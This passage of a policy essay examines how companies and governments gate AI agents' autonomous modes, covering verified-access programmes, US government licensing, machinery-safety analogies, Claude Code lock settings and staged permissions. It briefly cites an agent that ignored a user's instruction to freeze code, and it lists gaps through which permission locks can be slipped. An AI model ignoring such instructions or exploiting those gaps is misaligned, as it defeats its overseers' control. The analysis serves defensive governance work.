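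The programmes also check identity and purpose much more than skill in supervising an agent. A security key confirms who has logged in, but not whether they will review the agent's log. The certificates that Anthropic accepts, such as OSCP, come closer to a qualification, but they show expertise in breaking into systems, which does not guarantee that a person would notice if an agent had gone out of scope and accessed another company's server.

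The two questions arise together, however, in long unattended security work. In its launch post, OpenAI cited models that work alone "for hours or even days" as one reason for the programme. An agent with permission to exploit flaws can do far more damage overnight than one that only edits code. If the engineer mistypes one network address, the agent could spend the night attacking a stranger's systems. OpenAI tells organisations to keep their first job narrow, to name both the person who will run it and the person who will review it, and to keep humans involved in high-impact findings. This advice is sensible, but it includes no standard for the reviewer's competence.

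Identity checks would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI's own researchers would presumably have passed them. For unattended attacks, a developer could reasonably also ask for a list of permitted targets that the network enforces and a named person who can stop the run at any hour. Both would protect outsiders from honest customers' mistakes as well as from dishonest customers.

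### Structured access and later proposals

The idea behind these programmes predates the models. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should let people use an AI system without giving them a copy. He compared this to a keycard that opens only some rooms in a building. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can check users, limit what they do, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

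Shevlane thought that releasing only part of a system would not work, because any release with enough information for good uses would also have enough for bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some people found substitute code online and could use the full model, while others couldn't use it at all.

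His "use controls" cover who may use a system, for what purpose and how. A permission mode is part of how someone uses an agent, so structured access could in principle include controls on autonomy. The programmes so far have concentrated on who may use a system and for what purpose.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) outlines how access checks might work in biology. Basic knowledge would stay open to everyone. Laboratory protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR would require an identity check, which costs under $2 per person, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. The model would refuse these sensitive questions by default, because an attacker can split one obviously harmful question into several innocent-looking ones that an ordinary filter would allow.

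Wybitul estimated that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The share would probably be higher in cybersecurity, since ordinary programmers often ask about security flaws. He also warned that a certificate available in only some countries would shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere, and suggested manual approval for them in the meantime.

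Other proposals differ mainly in what an applicant has to show. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) borrows from banks, which must verify their customers to prevent money laundering, and suggests that developers could ask for identity documents and a statement of intended use. For cybersecurity, *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) recommends promoting low-risk capabilities widely, managing access to medium-risk ones, and denying high-risk ones to everyone except selected defenders. It gives defenders priority at every level, so a programme that kept attackers out but took months to admit a hospital would fail by its standard.

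*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) comes closest to a rule about autonomy. Its top tier includes systems whose abilities as autonomous agents could cause serious harm. Access would depend on legitimate need, an organisation that takes responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse, and a log would trace each use to an accountable party. But the tier depends on what the system can do, not on the mode the user chooses, so an engineer who approved each command would face the same conditions as one who left the system to run unsupervised.

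### The US government as gatekeeper

Until June 2026, American developers chose their own customers. That month the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. Developers can enforce a rule about who may use a model only as precisely as they can check users' identities. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* explains that Anthropic had no immediate way to tell which users were foreign, so it had to withdraw both models from everyone.

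On 26 June, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. The company complied but said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable, told reporters he found no risk in it that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose.

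Both restrictions were temporary. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, although Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organisations. The government's role lasted longer. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves companies' releases. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval, though the White House called participation voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concluded that the government had, in practice, created a licensing system.

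Under a licensing system with published rules, applicants would at least know what to do. The administration finalised a framework for testing new models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By September, companies were competing to become "trusted partners", who can use the most advanced models before the public, without knowing the criteria, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition from the left and right that wanted the framework published. The companies that had read it were big, and open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump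 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

There may be a good reason to keep some of this secret, since a detailed list of what the government tests for could show attackers which abilities it considers most dangerous. But that reason hardly applies to the criteria for choosing partners. Anthropic publishes what evidence it wants for Red Team Access, including the names of acceptable certificates, and rejected applicants can reapply with better evidence after seven days.

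### What each gatekeeper knows

A developer's main advantage is that it can see many customers' activity at once. If the same pattern of attack appears in five accounts, the developer may notice it, while each customer sees only its own activity. Anthropic requires everyone in its cyber programme, except some organisations, to let it retain data for this purpose. A developer can also change its safeguards the same day, which no legislature can do.

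When an agent starts probing a server, the developer can't easily tell whether the server belongs to the customer, so it relies largely on the customer's word that the test is authorised. The developer also has commercial reasons to approve large customers quickly, even if a purchase doesn't officially guarantee approval.

The government has knowledge that developers lack. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that the government can use classified intelligence about who is planning attacks. It also found that Glasswing's launch partners included 12 major technology firms, while federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. A government could correct that by giving water companies and hospitals early access. It can also legally require developers to vet users, even if they would rather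 not.

Favouritism is more serious when the government decides who gets access. A customer that OpenAI refuses can apply to Anthropic, but a company that the government refuses may have no other way to get the leading closed models. ABC News reported that by June 2026 the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk, after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. This doesn't show that the order against Anthropic's models was retaliation, but outsiders have no good way to rule that out when the criteria are secret.

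Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access would concentrate power in AI companies, and replied that the companies could hand decisions to other bodies or governments could regulate them. The events of 2026 suggest that this only helps if the new gatekeeper publishes its rules and lets people challenge its decisions. Anthropic and the US government already review every application for Specialized Access, the company's most restricted tier, together. Joint review seems reasonable for testing a power grid, where the government may know more about the threat and the developer may know more about the model.

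The decision to allow an ordinary overnight run like the engineer's is better left to the employer, and a developer can help most by supplying the controls. Both developers already let administrators give restricted capabilities to only some staff, and they could do the same for high-autonomy modes. An employer could then limit bypass mode to people who had passed its own competence test.

### Who gets left out

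Independent researchers find many of the flaws that larger organisations go on to fix, but they can't apply for the top tiers at either company. This restriction matters more with newer models. At OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red reduces them on the later GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. An individual with full approval therefore gets no extra help from the newest general models.

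Small firms can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but some will struggle to qualify. A testing firm can qualify with one strong piece of evidence in its own name, such as recent public credit for finding a flaw. Without that, it needs a business registration at least a year old, evidence from recent work and at least two certified testers. A consultant who works alone can't meet the last condition.

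Honest applicants can also lose access by accident. OpenAI recently removed access from some individual Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. Daybreak also isn't available in every region.

Even a fairly accurate check can turn away many more defenders than attackers, because many more defenders apply. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom ten are attackers, and the check stops 90% of attackers and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else. It would stop nine attackers and refuse about 500 honest people. The check could still be worthwhile if one attacker could shut down a hospital, but the number of wrongful refusals is a strong argument for a quick manual review of borderline cases.

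Both companies have tried to soften the effect. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI offers subsidised access to nonprofits, critical infrastructure and open-source maintainers. But money may not be the main obstacle. Lawfare argues that neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into better defences at the organisations that need them most. A small hospital with no security staff won't gain much from these offers because it has nobody to fill in the application.

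### The limit set by open-weight models

All these gates depend on the developer keeping the model on its own servers. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its developer can't check who is using it or take it back, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The gap in cybersecurity is probably more relevant here, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put it at six to seven months. The government's framework seems unlikely to limit access to open-weight models, since *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it would exempt them.

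Verified access therefore gives defenders time. Anthropic described Glasswing as a window in which defenders could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. The value of that window depends on how quickly defenders can use it, and slow approval leaves legitimate defenders with less of it. About two months passed between the first Glasswing partners' access and the announcement that 150 more organisations would join. An organisation admitted after two months would have one month left to find and fix its flaws if attackers caught up after three months, and four months if they caught up after six.

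Restrictions on autonomy have a similar limit, because people who run an open-weight model in their own software can let it work for as long as they like. This matters less for the overnight run than for hacking in general, because even a model the engineer downloads without anyone's permission can't change the payroll database unless the company gives it access.

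## Enforcing permission and taking it away

A written rule about who may run agents overnight won't stop anyone else from pressing Shift+Tab to turn on a high-autonomy mode. The company also needs a control that still works when people are in a hurry, and a way to withdraw permission. Factories have needed both for decades because many machines are safe in one mode but dangerous in another.

### Switches that lock

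A robot arm might work at full speed behind a closed fence, but slowly when the gate is open and a technician is adjusting it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires a selector that can be locked in each position when a machine's modes need different protective measures. The manufacturer may replace the selector with another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. A key card would do this. The section on selectors does not define who belongs in each category.

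A factory can let only a few people start a dangerous mode while letting anyone nearby stop it, because stopping follows a different rule. The selected mode overrides every other mode except the emergency stop, which must work at all times. On a machine with several control positions, using one disables the others, except for their stop controls. Releasing the emergency stop must allow someone to restart the machine but must not restart it automatically.

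The same arrangement suits agents, because stopping one by mistake usually costs little. If a lost night's work costs $20 and a dangerous action costs $10,000, as in the earlier examples, a colleague who notices something odd should stop the run if they think the chance of harm is more than 1 in 500. On the payroll system, the threshold would be 1 in 5,000.

That calculation assumes that stopping itself does no damage. An agent interrupted halfway through moving salary records could leave the database unusable. The European Union requires an emergency stop to act without creating new risks, and to halt connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. For the overnight run, the engineer should have the agent move records in batches that either finish or leave the database unchanged. The stop command should also end any other agents the first agent has started and cancel any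 jobs it has queued.

The regulation is especially strict about running a machine with a guard removed. The selector must then disable all other modes, allow dangerous functions only while the operator holds a control, limit them to reduced-risk conditions, and prevent the machine's sensors from triggering them. If the manufacturer can't meet all four conditions, it must provide a safe zone in some other way. Using bypass mode resembles running a machine without its guard. An overnight run would fail the second condition because nobody is holding a control. The closest equivalent to a safe zone is a disposable container.

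None of this binds a company that uses a coding agent, because the regulation covers machinery and mostly addresses manufacturers. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, but the 2006 directive it replaces has almost the same rule on selectors. The rules for AI inside machines are less settled. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that the EU removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules in May 2026. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation.

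American law comes closer to a rule about named people. Before servicing a machine that could injure them by starting unexpectedly, workers must cut off its energy and usually lock the switch or valve. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a standard from the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, allows only an "authorized employee" who is doing the servicing to apply the lock, which must identify them. Workers whose duties include servicing need this status, whatever their rank. The employer must train them, record their names and training dates, and retrain them when the machines or procedures change in ways the standard lists. At least once a year, another authorized employee must inspect how people follow the procedure.

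OSHA also distinguishes locks from tags. A tag warns people not to start the machine but can't stop them from doing so, and the standard requires employers to teach workers that tags can create a false sense of security. Jason Lemkin's instruction to freeze the code was only a warning, like a tag, and the agent violated it.

The standard also doesn't accept a selector switch as a way to isolate a machine. The worker has to cut the power, for example at a circuit breaker, and verify that it is off. Changing an agent's permission mode is like turning the selector. To be sure that an agent can't alter the payroll database, the company has to revoke the agent's password and check that the agent can no longer connect.

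### Locks in software

In Claude Code, administrators can block high-autonomy modes through managed settings, which users can't override. Setting `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode` to "disable" blocks bypass mode, and `permissions.disableAutoMode` does the same for auto mode. Setting only the default mode doesn't restrict users to it. The company's default overrides the user's own, but the user can still switch modes once the session has started.

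Administrators can put these settings in a file on each computer, send them through device management software, or publish them from Anthropic's web console. Different groups can receive different files. Anthropic says Enterprise customers can also configure each group separately in the console, but its separate guide to console settings describes this as unsupported, so administrators should test it before relying on it. *Codex CLI Enterprise Managed Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026) describes group-based policies for OpenAI's Codex too.

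The software handles some administrator errors well. If someone mistypes the value of the bypass lock, recent versions of Claude Code treat the lock as on. But there are several gaps that a company could easily miss:

- Engineers with administrator rights on their own laptops can edit the settings file.
- By default, Claude Code follows one source of managed settings and ignores most of what the others contain. A bypass lock in the laptop file could stop working when a colleague publishes an unrelated policy in the console.
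- Sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read the laptop file, and Cowork sessions don't fetch the console settings.
- On a computer that has never received the console settings, a session can start without them if the download fails. An administrator can make the software refuse to start instead.
- Console changes can take up to an hour to reach a session that is already running.

The last gap matters most when a company withdraws permission. An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so the company should stop the run and cancel the agent's passwords before changing the engineer's settings.

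Managed settings also bind only Claude Code. An engineer who connects the same model to another program is outside them.

### One policy for three groups

Suppose the company wants to keep auto mode available for ordinary work, let qualified engineers run agents on live systems, and have people review the few irreversible changes. It could divide its technical staff as follows.

| | Unqualified engineers | Engineers qualified for a live system | Release reviewers |
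|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Available | Available | Disabled |
| Bypass mode | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled |
| What the agent can reach | Test systems | The live system named in the approval, for one night | The live system, while the reviewer is present |
| How people join | Automatically | Pass the test for that system | Catch more than 91% of seeded errors |
| Who can stop a run | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |

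The first two groups have the same permission modes, because passing the test gives an engineer's agent access to a live system, not a more autonomous mode. Taking auto mode away from the unqualified group would push them towards Manual mode, where Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands. The release reviewers lose auto mode because the company wants their judgement on each command. The 91% requirement is the break-even rate given earlier for payroll. If nobody meets it, the group should stay empty and the company should find a way to make those changes reversible.

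To let anyone use bypass mode inside a disposable container, the company would put the bypass lock in the file on staff laptops and leave it out of the container. It would also have to keep the lock out of the console settings, because those could still apply to an engineer working in the container.

Each group should exist in the company's staff directory, so that moving a person out of a group also removes their access to its settings and passwords. Anthropic's roles work similarly. According to Anthropic, members with custom roles get only the features granted by the roles assigned to their groups, rather than everything the organisation has switched on.

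### What people do when prompts annoy them

Many users had loosened the controls themselves before auto mode became the default. Besides the 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, Anthropic reported that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a terminal command. The 62% is harder to interpret because it includes both people who silenced one harmless prompt and people who work in bypass mode every day.

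The rules people write to approve commands in advance are more worrying. About half of terminal users already had such rules, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any command that ran through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Almost half of terminal users had therefore in effect switched off per-action approval if those percentages are of all terminal users, or about a quarter if they are only of those who had written rules.

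Auto mode ignores these very broad rules, but they take effect again when the user leaves it. Its classifier is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside address. To take one of these actions, a user has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. If bypass mode is one keystroke away, users who run into this restriction, the strictest in auto mode, may switch to bypass mode, which has no rules.

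Strict gates can also push people towards tools the company doesn't control. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, almost half of the employees who used AI said they had done so in ways that broke company policy. A rule alone, then, doesn't ensure that people follow it. But the survey doesn't show that strict rules cause more violations, since it covered a single point in time, relied on people's own reports and mostly concerned chatbots. Companies with more rules could also have more violations simply because there are more rules to break.

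The risk of evasion is a good reason to leave auto mode ungated, but a weak reason to leave bypass mode ungated on laptops. In the earlier example of a gate on bypass mode, 5% of refused sessions moved to an unapproved tool without checks. With the other assumptions unchanged, that share would have to reach about 82% before the gate did more harm than good, because users who switch from bypass mode have no checks to lose. For a gate on auto mode, the break-even point was only 11%. The real break-even point for bypass mode is somewhat lower than 82%, since an unapproved tool may also leave no log and send company code to an unknown firm.

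Evasion also matters less when the company restricts access to the database instead of the agent. If only approved overnight accounts can change payroll records, an engineer who installs an unapproved agent still can't use it to change them. The company should then make approval quick, because an engineer who can get a one-night password in twenty minutes has little reason to look for another way in.

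### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla ran the largest experiment in making people earn access to an autonomous mode. In September 2021 it let owners request the beta version of Full Self-Driving, a system that steers and navigates on city streets while the driver supervises. Applicants first had to let the company score their driving from 0 to 100, based on hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, collision warnings, and times the car switched off its driver assistance because the driver had ignored repeated warnings.

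In October Tesla gave the beta to about 1,000 owners with perfect scores. It lowered the required score in stages, to 80 by autumn 2022, and removed the requirement that November for everyone in North America who had bought the option. By January 2023 roughly 400,000 customers in the US and Canada had the beta.

Four of the five measures tracked how people drove manually. Only the last had much to do with supervising the software, which is a different skill, just as catching an AI agent's mistakes is different from writing good code. The score could also reward the wrong behaviour, because a driver who needed one more perfect day had a reason not to brake hard for a yellow light.

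Tesla's finance chief, Zachary Kirkhorn, told investors in October 2021 that customers using the Safety Score were 30% less likely to have a collision than those who weren't. These customers had volunteered, so they may have been more careful to begin with. But *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) found a reduction of the same size using records from a large American car insurer. It compared drivers' claims during a monitoring period with the same drivers' claims afterwards, which makes it much more likely that monitoring changed how people drove. The comparison also implies that much of the extra care disappeared when the monitoring ended.

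This evidence supports keeping a record of how people use a mode more than it supports an entry test. It doesn't show whether the score threshold made the beta safer. Tesla does not seem to have published crash rates for beta users by score, or from before and after it removed the threshold. The threshold also couldn't protect anyone from a faulty update. In October 2021, when it was still close to its strictest, Tesla withdrew a new version within about a day because it caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking, and later recalled 11,704 cars.

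Tesla suspended a driver's access to the beta after several episodes in which the driver ignored warnings to pay attention. Tesla was therefore measuring supervision directly, and it continued to do so after admitting the driver.

### Utah's staged pilot

Utah is loosening supervision based on the AI's record rather than the person's. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions after the software makes them, and after that checks a weekly sample.

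If the software made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, it would have a 61% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without such a mistake, but only an 8% chance of getting through all 500. The second stage therefore provides much of the evidence, but by then a bad prescription may reach the patient before the physician sees it. Utah can accept this risk because the software is allowed to choose only from a short list of skin treatments, but the same schedule would look reckless for heart drugs.

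A company could use similar stages for a new agent on a live system. The owner might approve each of the first 100 changes before it takes effect, review the next 400 the following morning, and then check a sample. Moving to the next stage should also depend on the agent's error rate, so if the owner had to correct eight of the first 100 changes, the agent should stay at the first stage. The company should also plant a few errors in the changes under review to check that the owner is still looking.

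### Authority that changes during a run

Staged permission usually assumes that nothing important changes between reviews. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes recalculating what an agent may do whenever the reasons for trusting it change.

The person or organisation in charge first sets a ceiling, the most the agent may ever do. The system then collects evidence about the agent, such as test results, and keeps only what is still valid and applies to present conditions. That evidence supports certain claims, for example that the agent trades safely when markets are calm. A policy turns the claims into the agent's current authority, which can never exceed the ceiling:

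**current authority ⪯ ceiling**

The symbol ⪯ means "no more permissive in any respect". An agent with access to one database more than the ceiling allows would break the rule, even if its spending limit were lower than the ceiling's.

The system raises a version number each time the current authority changes. In Shajari's example, the system approves a trading order under version 41 and places it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the version becomes 42. The last checkpoint rejects the order because it has the old number, even though it was properly approved. If the system allows a second attempt, the order needs full approval under the new limits.

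The overnight run has the same weakness. The payroll owner signs the approval at six, the company's backup system fails at midnight, and the agent deletes the old records at two. The approval was sound when given, but it depended on a backup that no longer works. Under Shajari's scheme, the failure would reduce the agent's authority, perhaps to reading files and preparing changes, and the database would reject the deletion.

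So far the evidence is thin. Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios in simulated trading. These tests show that the software applies its rules as intended, but not that it prevents harm, and Shajari doesn't claim that they do. A company would also have to list in advance what each approval depends on. If someone forgot to list the backup, the software would give no protection when the backup failed.

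The scheme can reduce authority and also restore it when the evidence improves. For most companies, I would be wary of restoring it automatically at night.

The system can reduce an agent's authority by itself, but a person should restore it, just as releasing an emergency stop does not restart a machine. If a deletion stops because the backup fails, it shouldn't restart automatically when the backup works again.

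### Expiry, incidents and appeals

A company needs to decide in advance how permission ends and how people get it back. The times below are suggestions.

| Event | What happens immediately | How permission returns |
|---|---|---|
| The permission reaches its end date | The engineer leaves the qualified group | A retest, or renewal by the system's owner |
| The developer releases a new model | The new model runs on test systems only | The engineer passes a short test based on its mistakes |
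| An agent causes harm, or nearly does | Someone stops the run, cancels its passwords and saves the log | A review within two working days |
| An emergency arises with no qualified person available | The on-call manager grants access for four hours | It doesn't: the access expires |
| An engineer appeals | The engineer keeps working on test systems | A decision within five working days |

Permission should lapse unless someone renews it, as a pilot's permission to fly does after too long without practice. The company should refuse to start a run that would outlast the engineer's permission, because stopping the run halfway could do more damage than letting it finish.

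**Model updates.** According to Anthropic, choosing a default model in Claude Code's managed settings doesn't prevent users from picking another, so an administrator also has to set a list of available models. The short test suggested earlier, in which an engineer must catch four of five seeded errors, would wrongly fail about 8% of people who catch 90% of errors on average. Anyone who fails should be able to take the full test before losing access.

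**Incidents.** Removing anyone whose agent causes harm would mostly punish bad luck. Under the earlier assumptions, an engineer who runs an agent in auto mode on 250 nights a year has a 24% chance of at least one dangerous action getting through. In a team of 20 equally careful engineers, a one-strike rule would remove about five every year. Counting blocked commands would be worse, because at Gusto's rate of one session in ten having a blocked command, an engineer would collect three in about six weeks.

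The review should ask whether the request was vague, the access too broad or the agent at fault, and suspend the engineer only for something they could reasonably have avoided. It should also be more lenient with people who report their own mistakes. The FAA, for example, generally won't suspend a pilot's licence over an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to a NASA-run programme within ten days, has a clean recent record, and the violation involved no accident or crime. Without some such protection, an engineer who finds a damaged database table has a strong reason to repair it without telling anyone.

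**Emergency exceptions.** The lockout standard has a useful model for handling emergencies. If a worker goes home and leaves a lock on a machine that the factory needs, the employer may remove it under a procedure written in advance, according to the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2018). The employer must check that the worker has left the site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know about the removal before they start work again. Similarly, if wages are due and no qualified engineer can be reached, the on-call manager could try to contact the system's owner, record the attempt, grant access to that one system, and tell the owner before anyone works on it the next morning.

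Exceptions tend to become routine. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a hospital records system that let staff override its normal limits, and concluded that the overrides were too common to count as exceptions. A company that grants more than one or two exceptions a month probably has too few qualified people or a test that is too hard to schedule.

**Appeals.** Appeals should be heard by someone other than the person who suspended the engineer. That reviewer should see the request, the agent's log and the access the agent had. An engineer who disputes a test result should get a new test with different errors, graded by someone who doesn't know whose answers they are. The company should count how many appeals succeed. If it reverses a third of its suspensions, it is suspending people on poor evidence and should change what triggers a suspension.
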